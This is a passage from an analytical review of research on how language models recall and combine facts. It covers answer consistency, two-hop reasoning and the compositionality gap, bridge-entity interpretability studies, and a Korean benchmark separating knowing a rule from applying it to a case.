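The score compares only whether the short and long answers are correct. The First Punic War lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. If a model answers "264 to 243 BCE" to the short question and "264 to 241 AD" in the long answer, both are wrong, so the fact counts as aligned. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treat two wrong answers as a gap in knowledge, and one right and one wrong answer as a failure to retrieve knowledge the model has.

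A high score can therefore go with poor recall, as in this invented example:

| Fact | Asked separately | In the long answer | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |

Alignment is 80%, although the model got only two facts right when asked separately and one in the long answer. A signed version of the score gives 1 point when both answers are right, −1 when both are wrong and 0 for a mismatch. Here the average is −0.4.

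Nearly all the models had alignment scores between 73% and 78%. Their signed scores ranged from −0.51 to −0.01, so every model had more facts wrong in both formats than right in both. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues see the narrow range of alignment scores as a sign that this level of consistency is intrinsic to current models. But models with similar alignment scores can fail at very different rates. At 75% alignment, a signed score of −0.01 means that 37% of facts are right in both formats, while a score of −0.51 means that only 12% are. The 25% of facts that are right in only one format are a much bigger problem for the second model, because it gets far fewer facts right in both.

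Most mismatches were facts that the model got right when asked separately but wrong in the long answer. For the model that got 37% right in both formats, this implies that between 25% and 40% of the facts it got right separately were marked wrong in the long answer. Some of these may be omissions, since the grader marked a fact as wrong if the long answer left it out.

### Position and runs of errors

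In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall increasingly hard. But another language model, o3-mini, wrote the questions from the articles and may have put the easier facts first. The study doesn't report accuracy by position when the questions were asked separately, which would show whether the fifth fact was harder even on its own. Shuffling the five requests would test this better.

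Right and wrong answers also came in runs. A model was right about 45% of the time after a right answer and 57% of the time after four in a row. It was right about 30% of the time after a wrong answer and 24% of the time after three in a row. The researchers interpret this as momentum, with each success or error making another more likely. This could happen because the model's earlier answers become part of its input.

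Differences in topic difficulty could produce the same runs, though. Suppose a model gets each fact right with a probability of 60% on easy topics and 20% on hard ones, with equal numbers of both, and its earlier answers have no effect. Four right answers in a row almost always mean that the topic is easy:

$$P(\text{easy} \mid \text{4 right}) = \frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4 + 0.2^4} \approx 0.99$$

The next answer is then right about 60% of the time, compared with 33% after a single wrong answer. The same calculation gives 50% after a right answer and 24% if the first three are all wrong. These figures are close to the reported ones, even though the example contains no momentum. SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics, and its figures appear to combine strong and weak models, which would have the same effect. The runs are therefore very weak evidence that one error causes the next.

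Researchers could check whether the same runs appear in the separate answers, where the model can't see its earlier ones. If they do, topic difficulty is probably the cause. Researchers could also insert a right or wrong first answer and measure its effect on the rest.

### Comparing the model's internal activity

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also examined whether a model uses the same internal parts in both formats. They took 240 facts from four small Qwen models, which had answered half of the facts correctly in both formats and the other half in only one. For each token of an answer, they switched off the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers one at a time and measured how much this lowered the token's score. They then looked for a small set of parts that could restore at least 90% of the original score.

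The sets for the short and long answers overlapped more when both answers were right. On average, the two sets shared 31.6% of their combined parts for these facts and 27.2% for the mismatches. A simple classifier using six measures of similarity told the two groups apart with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

This doesn't show that different internal processing causes the mismatches. In a mismatch, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so the two usually contain different words. Producing different words would probably involve somewhat different parts of the network, whatever the reason for the error. The method also needs both finished answers, so it can't be used to predict a failure. Comparing the model's activity just before each answer begins would be more informative.

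### What these failures share with mediated queries

In all these tests, a model answers a question about a fact correctly but misses that fact in another prompt. The table compares the changes with Alex's story.

| Change | Shared with a mediated query | Missing from the change |
|---|---|---|
| Another name | Same fact and answer, reached through different words | A story and a need to refer back to it; the story also keeps the usual name |
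| Another language | Same fact in less familiar surroundings | A story; the question still names the entity and asks for the fact directly |
| Five facts together | Other text around the fact, which may interfere with recall | An indirect question; the model is told exactly which facts to give |

Recall fails in all three cases even without a scenario, so a drop in accuracy on mediated queries isn't enough to show that scenarios pose a special problem. Liu and colleagues' tests outside English combine a scenario with a change of language.

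A better test would apply all the changes to the same facts and models. KLAR would suit this because researchers have already used it for mediated queries and for comparisons between languages, with models of the same families and sizes. If Gemma-3-12B also misses most of the capitals it misses in the story when asked in Japanese or under another name, its recall of those facts is probably fragile in general. If it misses them only in the story, the scenario is the more likely cause.

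## Scenarios that describe the entity without naming it

So far, Alex's story has always named the country. Suppose Alex instead arrives in the country where Angela Merkel was chancellor and heads to its political capital. The right answer is still Berlin, but the prompt no longer includes the word "Germany". The model has to recall Germany from its weights before it can recall the capital.

Answering this version requires two facts: (Angela Merkel, chancellor of, Germany) and (Germany, capital, Berlin). *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) builds a two-hop question from two such facts, $(e_1, r_1, e_2)$ and $(e_2, r_2, e_3)$. The question gives $e_1$ and both relations and asks for $e_3$. The unnamed $e_2$, here Germany, is the bridge entity.

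### The compositionality gap

A model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap. Among the two-hop questions for which a model answers both single questions correctly, it is the share that the model gets wrong:

$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{\text{both single answers right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both single answers right}}$$

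*Layer-Order Inversion*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that created the mediated queries, reports results for Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-step questions about real entities. For 1,029 of the two-hop questions, the model answered both single questions correctly. It got 609 of these two-hop questions right and 420 wrong, so its gap was 420/1,029, or 41%. The gap excludes another 301 two-hop questions that the model failed, because it also missed at least one of the single facts.

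The gap is calculated like the conditional failure rate for mediated queries, but it measures a different failure. When the story names Germany, the model only has to recall the capital. In the Merkel version, the country exists only as a hidden state, which the model has to compute and then use to look up the capital. Two-hop inference can't explain why a model sends Alex to the wrong city when the story names Germany. It is the likely cause if the model answers both direct questions correctly and fails only in the Merkel version.

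### Right answers without the bridge

Merkel is a poor choice for a real test because her name and "Berlin" occur together in so many texts that a model could connect them without recalling Germany. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer the United States because it has often seen the actor and the country together. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

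Biran and colleagues used a simpler filter. They removed either the subject or the first relation from each question and discarded the question if the model still gave the right answer. In the Alex example, removing the first relation would leave "the capital of Angela Merkel". The filter removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. Without such filters, shortcuts make the compositionality gap look smaller than it is.

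### The first explanations

Biran and colleagues proposed that models fail because they find the bridge entity too late. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe the entity it represents. When Llama and Pythia models processed "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the bridge entity, John Lennon, usually became readable in the early layers at the end of the song's title, and the answer, Yoko Ono, appeared in later layers at the end of the prompt.

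A model passes through its layers only once per token. If it identifies Lennon in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. Researchers tested this with a method they call back-patching, which inserts a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. It gave the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had failed despite knowing both facts.

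This shows that rerunning part of the computation can help, but the rates are high partly because the test was lenient. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one pair counted. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at layer 11.9 on average in failed questions, compared with 8.9 in successful ones, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

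In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn the task. On the other 243 pairs, the models recalled the single facts. They did well on the two-hop questions when they could think first, but no better than chance when they couldn't.

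The researchers then tested whether the order of the layers was the cause. They trained the first-hop facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second-hop facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. They also point out that if a model scattered its facts evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. If ordering were the only problem, accuracy would therefore be about 50%, far above what they found.

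Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with one from its original training. For example, after learning a fictional person's favorite programming language, it had to name that language's creator. It got about 20% of such questions right without writing out its reasoning, compared with about 65% when the question named the language or other bridge entity.

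Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity makes two-hop questions difficult because it has two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce the word "Hay", but to answer the two-hop question, the model also has to recall another fact about Hay. The internal state that produces the word may not be suitable for recalling that fact.

### What small models learn from scratch

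Nobody knows exactly which combinations of facts a commercial model saw in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial facts. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with 273,600 two-hop facts, each of which combines two single facts. The two-hop facts drew on only 95% of the single facts, so the model learned the other 5% only in isolation.

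The researchers then tested new combinations. The table shows the results for this standard model and for a looped version, described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also seen in combinations | Also seen in combinations | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Also seen in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Also seen in combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
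| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model failed whenever it had seen the second fact only in isolation. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues first located the bridge entity, which was clearly readable by layer 5. They then ran a patching experiment. The facts were artificial, but the Merkel question can illustrate the steps:

1. Give the model the two-hop question about Merkel, and find the layer-5 state that represents Germany.
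2. Give it another fact that leads to Germany, such as which country won the men's football World Cup in 2014, and record the state for Germany there.
3. Put that state into the Merkel question in place of the original, and check whether the answer is still Berlin.

If the answer stays the same, the model represents Germany in much the same way regardless of how it reached that entity. The researchers also replaced the state of the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so that it couldn't already contain the original answer. Replacing the bridge state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model was using the bridge state.

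Early in training, the swap usually failed. It first began to work with states from facts that the model had also seen in combinations, and accuracy on new combinations of such facts rose at the same time. Later, it also worked with states from isolated facts, as the model got better at questions whose first fact was isolated. This is good evidence that a consistent representation of the bridge helps, although the swap's success rate and the model's accuracy could also rise together for some other reason.

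This doesn't explain the failures with an isolated second fact, since the model had already formed the bridge correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers had never learned to look up such facts. When the model answers a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must find an answer themselves. Accuracy on the failed combinations rose substantially when the researchers trained those layers further on the isolated facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens.

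Their main remedy is the looped model, which runs its four layers twice so that the same layers look up both facts. The hidden state for the bridge became much more similar to the one the model forms when it reads the entity's name, with their cosine similarity rising from about 0 to 0.81 (1 means the same direction). On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, a looped model of the same type was right 79% of the time when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

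### How much exposure does a fact need?

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and asked two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. One model whose initial training included only single facts answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions.

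They then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text. With the best mixture of formats, the model answered 76% of two-hop questions correctly for people who appeared in such statements but not in the later training on two-hop questions. For people who never appeared in two-hop statements, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with every mixture. Some mixtures damaged recall of single facts about these people, but recall was still 82% with the best mixture, so missing knowledge can't explain the low two-hop accuracy. Three-hop accuracy remained about 1% for everyone.

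Statements that named the bridge (the friend in this example) didn't help on their own, but statements that left out its name raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%. The model may therefore need training in recalling the bridge without reading its name.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined facts is necessary. However, the friends of unexposed people were also unexposed, so both facts in each of those questions were isolated. The experiment therefore can't show whether the first fact, the second or both caused the failure, though results from Zhang and colleagues suggest it was the second.

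Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that the requirement can be weaker. They trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and showed it each individual fact a second time with a meaningless token added, which moved the fact to the position of the second half of a two-hop question. The model then learned to combine even facts it had never seen in any combination, without any change to its architecture.

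This worked fully only when all the facts appeared in the shifted format, including those that the model also saw in two-hop examples. Without any two-hop examples, the model failed on everything, so it needed some of them to learn how to combine facts, but not one for every fact. The method depends on artificial sentences with fixed positions, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in ordinary text.

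Looping also has limits as a remedy. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a plain looped transformer on two-hop examples, with only two examples per fact used, compared with 7.2 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The model correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about entities it had never seen in combinations.

They then built models that turn the first pass's prediction back into a token vector and feed it to the second pass. For Alex, the second pass would receive a vector very close to the one for "Germany". Two of the three versions answered almost every such question when training scored only the final answers.

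Ordinary language models learn to predict every token, though. With this training, the best version peaked at an average of 78% and then got worse, ending between 14% and 86% across runs. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts but became less able to use the second after the first.

### Does a model recall the facts in order?

Most of these studies assume that a model finds the bridge entity before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* disputes this, using Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. When Llama 3 8B answered four-hop questions correctly, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many related entities at once and later layers select among them. They think a model fails when it recalls the answer too weakly in the early layers or doesn't select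 it strongly enough in the later ones.

For two-hop questions, they found the usual order, with the bridge entity appearing at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, so their objection applies mainly to longer chains. An answer could also appear early because of a shortcut. This study requires the model to know each individual fact, but that doesn't rule out shortcuts.

### Teaching a fact in a form the model can use

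Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, revisits the idea that the bridge has two roles. Shi taught models new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked who the head of state of that person's country was. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning answered about 30% of these questions correctly. In at least a quarter of their errors, they answered with the bridge, for example "Japan".

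Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches a model to say "Japan" without making the phrase "the person's country" mean Japan internally. The method adds a term to the training objective that compares two hidden states at the same layer $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

$d(s)$ is a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and $h_t$ is the state the model forms at the end of it. The target $e_t(o)$ is the state the original model forms when it reads "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Training reduces the distance between $h_t$ and $e_t(o)$. Another term keeps the model's states for descriptions of other people's countries from changing.

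The method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.49 on the benchmark that Balesni and colleagues built from invented first facts and real second facts. The ceiling was 0.67, the model's accuracy when the question named the bridge entity. The method therefore reached almost three quarters of the ceiling, compared with a quarter for ordinary fine-tuning.

The best evidence for the explanation is a patching experiment. In models trained by ordinary fine-tuning and several other methods, Shi replaced the bridge's hidden state with the one the original model forms when it reads the entity's name. In Qwen2.5 7B, this alone raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Using the hidden state for an unrelated entity instead gave at most 20%.

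The method also helped with facts the model already knew. Rewriting the first of two known facts in this way raised Qwen's accuracy at combining them from 75% to 89%. After an edit, however, Qwen still answered only 66% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation for other subjects, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Shi says that the model's reasoning is intact, whereas Zhang and colleagues say that the upper layers never learned it. The two claims are about different facts. Shi teaches a new first fact and relies on an old second fact, which may well have appeared in many combinations in the model's original training data. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models eventually handled that case once they represented the bridge consistently, but they failed when the second fact was the isolated one.

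The same distinction could explain a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. The model fails when both facts are invented, perhaps because the second is isolated, but sometimes succeeds when only the first is invented. If this explanation is right, the model should also fail when only the second fact is invented, even with Shi's method applied to the first.

The main conflict is over whether a model must be exposed to combinations of facts. Karmim and colleagues call this exposure necessary, but looped models and the shifted format both allow a model to combine facts that it saw only alone. I think the experiments support the narrower claim that a standard transformer needs some training that makes the second fact usable in the later layers, and that seeing the fact in combinations is the most natural way to get it.

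The layer explanation has also become weaker. The failed attempt to put facts in the right order suggests that the bridge has to arrive in a form that the next lookup can use, as well as early. Back-patching and looping both let the early layers process the bridge again, so their success is compatible with either explanation.

### Larger models, with and without thinking

Newer models are much better at answering two-hop questions without chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The questions leave little room for shortcuts or lucky guesses. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

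The two higher scores depend on filler text, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. Similarly, repeating "Let me think" helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall single facts. Gemini 3 Pro's thinking can't be turned off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible thinking as wrong. There is a small chance that some thinking went undetected.

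Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, used real facts from Wikidata to compare facts stored in a model's weights with facts given in the prompt. The model answered without thinking first. For facts in the weights, they used only questions for which the model had answered each individual fact correctly. For facts in the prompt, they gave the entities invented names and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains of facts. The table shows two-hop results from both studies.

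| Study | Models | Location of the facts | Accuracy without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | Weights | 60% |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4 | Weights | 31% |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Prompt | 100%, with the problem repeated |
| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | Weights | 37–64% |
| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | Prompt | 100% |

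The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models had a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%, even though they combined facts perfectly when they could read the facts. With four hops, their accuracy was 12% or lower when they had to recall the facts from their weights.

Models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a random network as a list of connections. The models almost always named a direct neighbour of a given point, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away is harder than following a chain, because the model has to search several routes and exclude direct neighbours.

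Thinking removes much of the difficulty because the model can write down the bridge and then read it. This is how the models trained by Balesni and colleagues went from chance to high accuracy on invented facts. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that a model trained to use intermediate states instead of a full written chain reaches similar accuracy on two-hop questions with less computation.

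Recent results for the strongest models mostly concern facts given in documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions that require linked look-ups in supplied texts. Both answered all 24 two-step questions correctly when the texts contained little distracting material, but only 67% and 57%, respectively, of the 21 five-step questions. These scores don't show how well the models combine facts stored in their weights.

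Alex's original story falls between the two cases, because the prompt contains the country but the model must recall the capital from its weights. Small base models may have trouble linking Alex's destination to the country, even before recalling the capital. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models with up to 8 billion parameters three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best models reached only about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

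Liu, Xiong and Schütze tested mediated queries on base models of similar size, so some of the models' errors could come from failing to follow the story. But Alex's story is easier in one respect, because it mentions only one country.

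## Applying a known rule to a particular case

In every version of Alex's story, the answer is a fact that the model could have memorized. Many practical questions also require applying a rule to a particular case. For example, South Korean employers must give workers 30 days' notice of dismissal, and a model can recall this rule but misjudge whether a given employer followed it.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, use the term "application demand" for the difficulty of connecting known facts or rules to a case. They built a Korean test that varies this demand and is meant to keep the required knowledge the same.

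### Four levels of application demand

Kim and colleagues use the notice rule to illustrate the upper three of their four levels. The table adds a question for the lowest.

| Level | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recall a fact or rule that is itself the answer | How many days' notice must an employer give? |
| A1 | Use a rule that plainly matches the stated facts | An employer dismisses a worker on the spot, without notice. Is this legal? |
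| A2 | Judge whether the case meets the condition of a single rule | An employer tells a worker not to come in "from a month from now". Is this enough notice? |
| A3 | Decide which of several competing rules governs the case | A worker's serious misconduct may justify immediate dismissal. Does the notice rule apply, or the exception? |

The A2 example is less simple than it looks because a month is usually at least 30 days, but a month from 10 February is only 28 days in most years.

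The A3 example also requires more knowledge than the others, because it is hard to make a rule more difficult to apply without bringing in other rules. According to a guide from the accounting network BDO, the law exempts an employer if the worker caused considerable difficulties to the business or deliberately damaged property, which is narrower than "serious misconduct". An employer who isn't exempt and gives no notice must pay about a month's wages instead, so even the A1 question has a more complicated answer than the simple rule suggests.

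On this scale, a direct question about Germany's capital is A0. Alex's trip to that capital is probably A1, because his destination is given in the story. If he arrives in Texas and heads to "the country's political capital", the question is closer to A3, because Austin and Washington are both candidates. The new questions in KLEAR are all A2 or A3, so answering them takes more judgement than answering most mediated queries.

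### Keeping the knowledge the same

Existing exams can't show how much application demand matters, because their questions also differ in the knowledge they require. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the application demand of 7,340 questions from three Korean collections, and it rated 61.1% of them A0. Three Korean models averaged 74.5% on the A0 questions and 88.5% on the A1 questions. This doesn't mean that applying a rule makes a question easier, because fewer of the A1 questions needed specialized professional knowledge (40%, compared with 65% of the A0 questions).

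KLEAR therefore builds new questions from old ones in four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 lists the knowledge behind an exam question, including the knowledge behind its wrong options, how the items relate to each other, and what the list excludes. Kim and colleagues call this list an anchor bundle.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a question with a higher application demand that stays within the list.
3. GPT-5.5 checks the question against 11 criteria, such as having one correct answer and needing no outside knowledge. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, also has to get the question wrong. A question that fails gets one revision.
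4. Professional annotators check the questions that pass, first without the list and then with it.

One exam question describes recovering traces of accelerant from fire debris by hanging charcoal above it in a closed container. The method is called adsorption because the charcoal captures accelerant vapour on its surface. The A2 version mentions only small black granules of carbon, so the model has to work out that they capture the vapour. The A3 version names activated carbon but adds clues that point to other methods, such as a hot-water bath for steam distillation and a vial of solvent for solvent extraction.

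GPT-5.5 wrote 1,964 candidate questions, of which 623 passed the automated checks. Annotators examined 301 of these, and 287 made it into the final test, 78 at A2 and 209 at A3.

To test the list's effect, Kim and colleagues generated 108 candidates without it and compared them with 108 generated with it for the same sources and target levels. Both sets of instructions told the model to keep the knowledge fixed. GPT-5.5 judged that 20.4% of the candidates generated without the list needed knowledge outside it, compared with 1.9% of those generated with it. The list was the standard for this judgment, so some of the 20.4% may have stayed within a reasonable reading of the original question.

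An A2 question needs one rule from the list, while an A3 question built from the same list needs at least two. A model is more likely to lack a rule that the A3 question needs, so lower accuracy at A3 could come partly from missing knowledge.

### Accuracy on the matched questions

Most A2 and A3 questions come from different sources, but 30 A1 exam questions each led to at least one question of both types. The table compares accuracy on these when no facts are supplied, averaged over the 30 sources.

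| Model | A2 accuracy (%) | A3 accuracy (%) | Sources with higher A2 accuracy | Sources with higher A3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 46.7 | 40.0 | 9 | 6 |
| A.X K1 | 51.7 | 21.7 | 15 | 4 |
| Solar Open | 38.3 | 23.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 33.3 | 20.0 | 8 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3 | 93.3 | 2 | 1 |

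Seven of the eight models did worse at A3, and GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well at both levels. All of them except Aya could think before answering, so extra reasoning time doesn't remove the drop.

The evidence for any single model is weak. A sign test, which works like McNemar's test, gives *p* = 0.09 for Qwen3.5 and 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only A.X K1's result is significant (*p* = 0.019), and it would not remain significant after correcting for eight tests. The consistent direction across models is more persuasive, but all the models answered the same questions, so a few unusually hard A3 questions could have lowered several scores at once.

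### The reasons for the errors

Kim and colleagues also examined why the three Korean models (K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open) got questions wrong. GPT-5.4 read each model's reasoning and classified the main cause of each error. In a knowledge failure, the model recalls something incorrectly or leaves out the rule it needs. In an application failure, it uses the right rule but makes a mistake about something such as the rule's conditions or an exception.

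For the 30 matched sources, application failures rose from 37.3% of errors at A1 to 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3, while knowledge failures fell from 41.8% at A1 to 14.3% at A3. Application failures also became more common as a share of all answers. The percentages imply 25 in 90 answers at A1 and 70 in 129 at A3, roughly double the rate, so their growing share of errors isn't due only to other errors becoming rarer.

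The fall in knowledge failures, from 28 in 90 answers at A1 to 13 in 129 at A3 by the same calculation, is harder to explain. If the A3 questions need at least the same knowledge as the A1 questions, a model that lacks it should fail about as often. Part of the fall may come from the choice of sources. Kim and colleagues mostly chose exam questions that at least two of these three models had missed, which favours questions that test gaps in the models' knowledge or that the models missed by chance.

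The method for classifying errors also changed. For the exam questions, GPT-5.4 compared each answer with a model-written solution. For the new questions, which a model had written to test application, GPT-5.4 used that model's reasoning instead. This could make an ambiguous error look more like an application failure. Kim and colleagues checked the ratings of application demand against those of two human annotators, but report no similar check for the causes assigned to errors.

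### Supplying the facts

A more direct test is to give the model the facts and ask again. GPT-5.4 wrote three statements of fact from each list, without seeing the questions. In another version of the test, the model being tested also received statements about how the facts apply, such as which condition decides between two rules. The table shows error counts calculated from the published results.

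| Models | A2, no help | A2, facts supplied | A3, no help | A3, facts supplied | A3, facts and how they apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Korean models (234 answers at A2, 627 at A3) | 119 | 31 | 395 | 203 | 117 |
| Qwen3.5 (78 and 209) | 18 | 4 | 65 | 40 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (78 and 209) | 6 | 1 | 38 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (78 and 209) | 7 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

At A2, supplying the facts removed most errors. At A3, it removed about half of the Korean models' errors and only a quarter of GPT-6.1 Sol's. The smaller reduction at A3 is the study's best evidence that competing rules cause errors even when a model has the facts.

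Supplying the facts can also correct errors that aren't knowledge failures. GPT-5.4 classified only 19.5% of the Korean models' A3 errors as knowledge failures, but supplying the facts cut the number of errors by 49%. An earlier test on 702 of the original exam questions shows this more clearly. When Kim and colleagues supplied the relevant knowledge, K-EXAONE corrected 91.0% of the errors in which it had misremembered a fact, but also 75.9% of those in which it had stated the right rule and misjudged its scope. For Solar Open, the figures were 84.7% and 78.9%.

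The supplied facts probably help with application too, by showing the model which rules matter and restating their conditions. Some errors would also disappear if the model tried again, because its answers vary. Asking again with no facts, or with irrelevant ones, would measure how many.

The remaining errors are better evidence of the cause. K-EXAONE still got 24% of the misjudged cases wrong, compared with 9% of the misremembered facts. But three statements may not include everything a question needs, since the lists have 4 to 17 items, with a median of 8.

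When A.X K1 answered the fire-debris question without help, it recognized that the carbon had captured the vapour but chose "headspace method" because the capture happened in the space above the debris. Given definitions of all the methods, it switched to "solvent extraction", which was also wrong. It answered correctly only after it was given another statement, that the method depends on how the vapour is recovered rather than where.

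Kim and colleagues count that statement as help with application, but it could equally be a rule the model didn't know. Lawyers, for example, have to learn which rule takes priority when two conflict. The errors that remain after the model receives the facts are therefore best treated as possible application failures.

### How the selection and format affect the results

Keeping only questions that GPT-5-nano missed probably makes the gap between A2 and A3 look smaller. For questions built from A1 sources, the model correctly answered 74% of the first A2 versions and 64% of the A3 versions, so the screening removed more easy questions from A2 than from A3.

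It can also favour bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong, which helps the question pass. The other checks should catch many such mistakes, but the annotators were professional data annotators, not specialists in law or fire investigation. Without help, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the key on 92.0% of all the questions, which suggests that few answers are wrong. However, it comes from the same company as the models that wrote and screened the questions, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may favour it. GPT-6.1 Sol's equal scores at A2 and A3 are therefore limited evidence that the newest models have overcome the problem.

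The multiple-choice format helps models by listing the candidate answers, whereas a real client who asks about a dismissal doesn't supply a list of rules. Guessing also gives a score of 20% to 25%, about what Aya gets at A3.

### Cases from law and medicine

*Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice and essay questions from the Korean bar exam, with and without the court precedents that expert solutions cite. The precedents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiple-choice score from 66.1% to 89.3%, removing about two thirds of its errors. They raised its essay score from 60.5% to 74.9%, recovering only about a third of the lost points. This fits the idea that multiple-choice questions hide some of the difficulty models have in applying rules. But the two sets contain different questions, and the essays may also require statutes, which Oh and colleagues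 didn't supply.

Law professors' comments in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) point to the same conclusion. Supplying the statutes cut complaints about missing or wrong laws from 11 of 32 commented answers to 6 of 36. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts barely changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. The samples are small, and the models (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) are now old.

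Medical studies report some much larger gaps, but not all of them measure application. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) found that six models averaged 91.8% when judging statements about the relevant medical knowledge but only 25% on the clinical problems that used it. Random guessing among the three possible labels would score 33%, so the models seem to disagree systematically with the answer key. One type of problem gives patients' measurements after taking a drug, followed by the claim that the treatment was effective. The claim is unproven without a comparison group, but the key labels it a contradiction. The study defines a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true, so "neutral" seems the better answer.

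*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models scored at least 97.5% on multiple-choice questions about guidelines but earned only 18% to 45% of the points for interpreting real laboratory reports. Some of those points required the model to name a supporting source, which the prompt didn't ask for, so a correct interpretation could lose points. The models scored higher on applying the evidence to the patient (36.6% on average) than on stating the rule and its source (16.5%).

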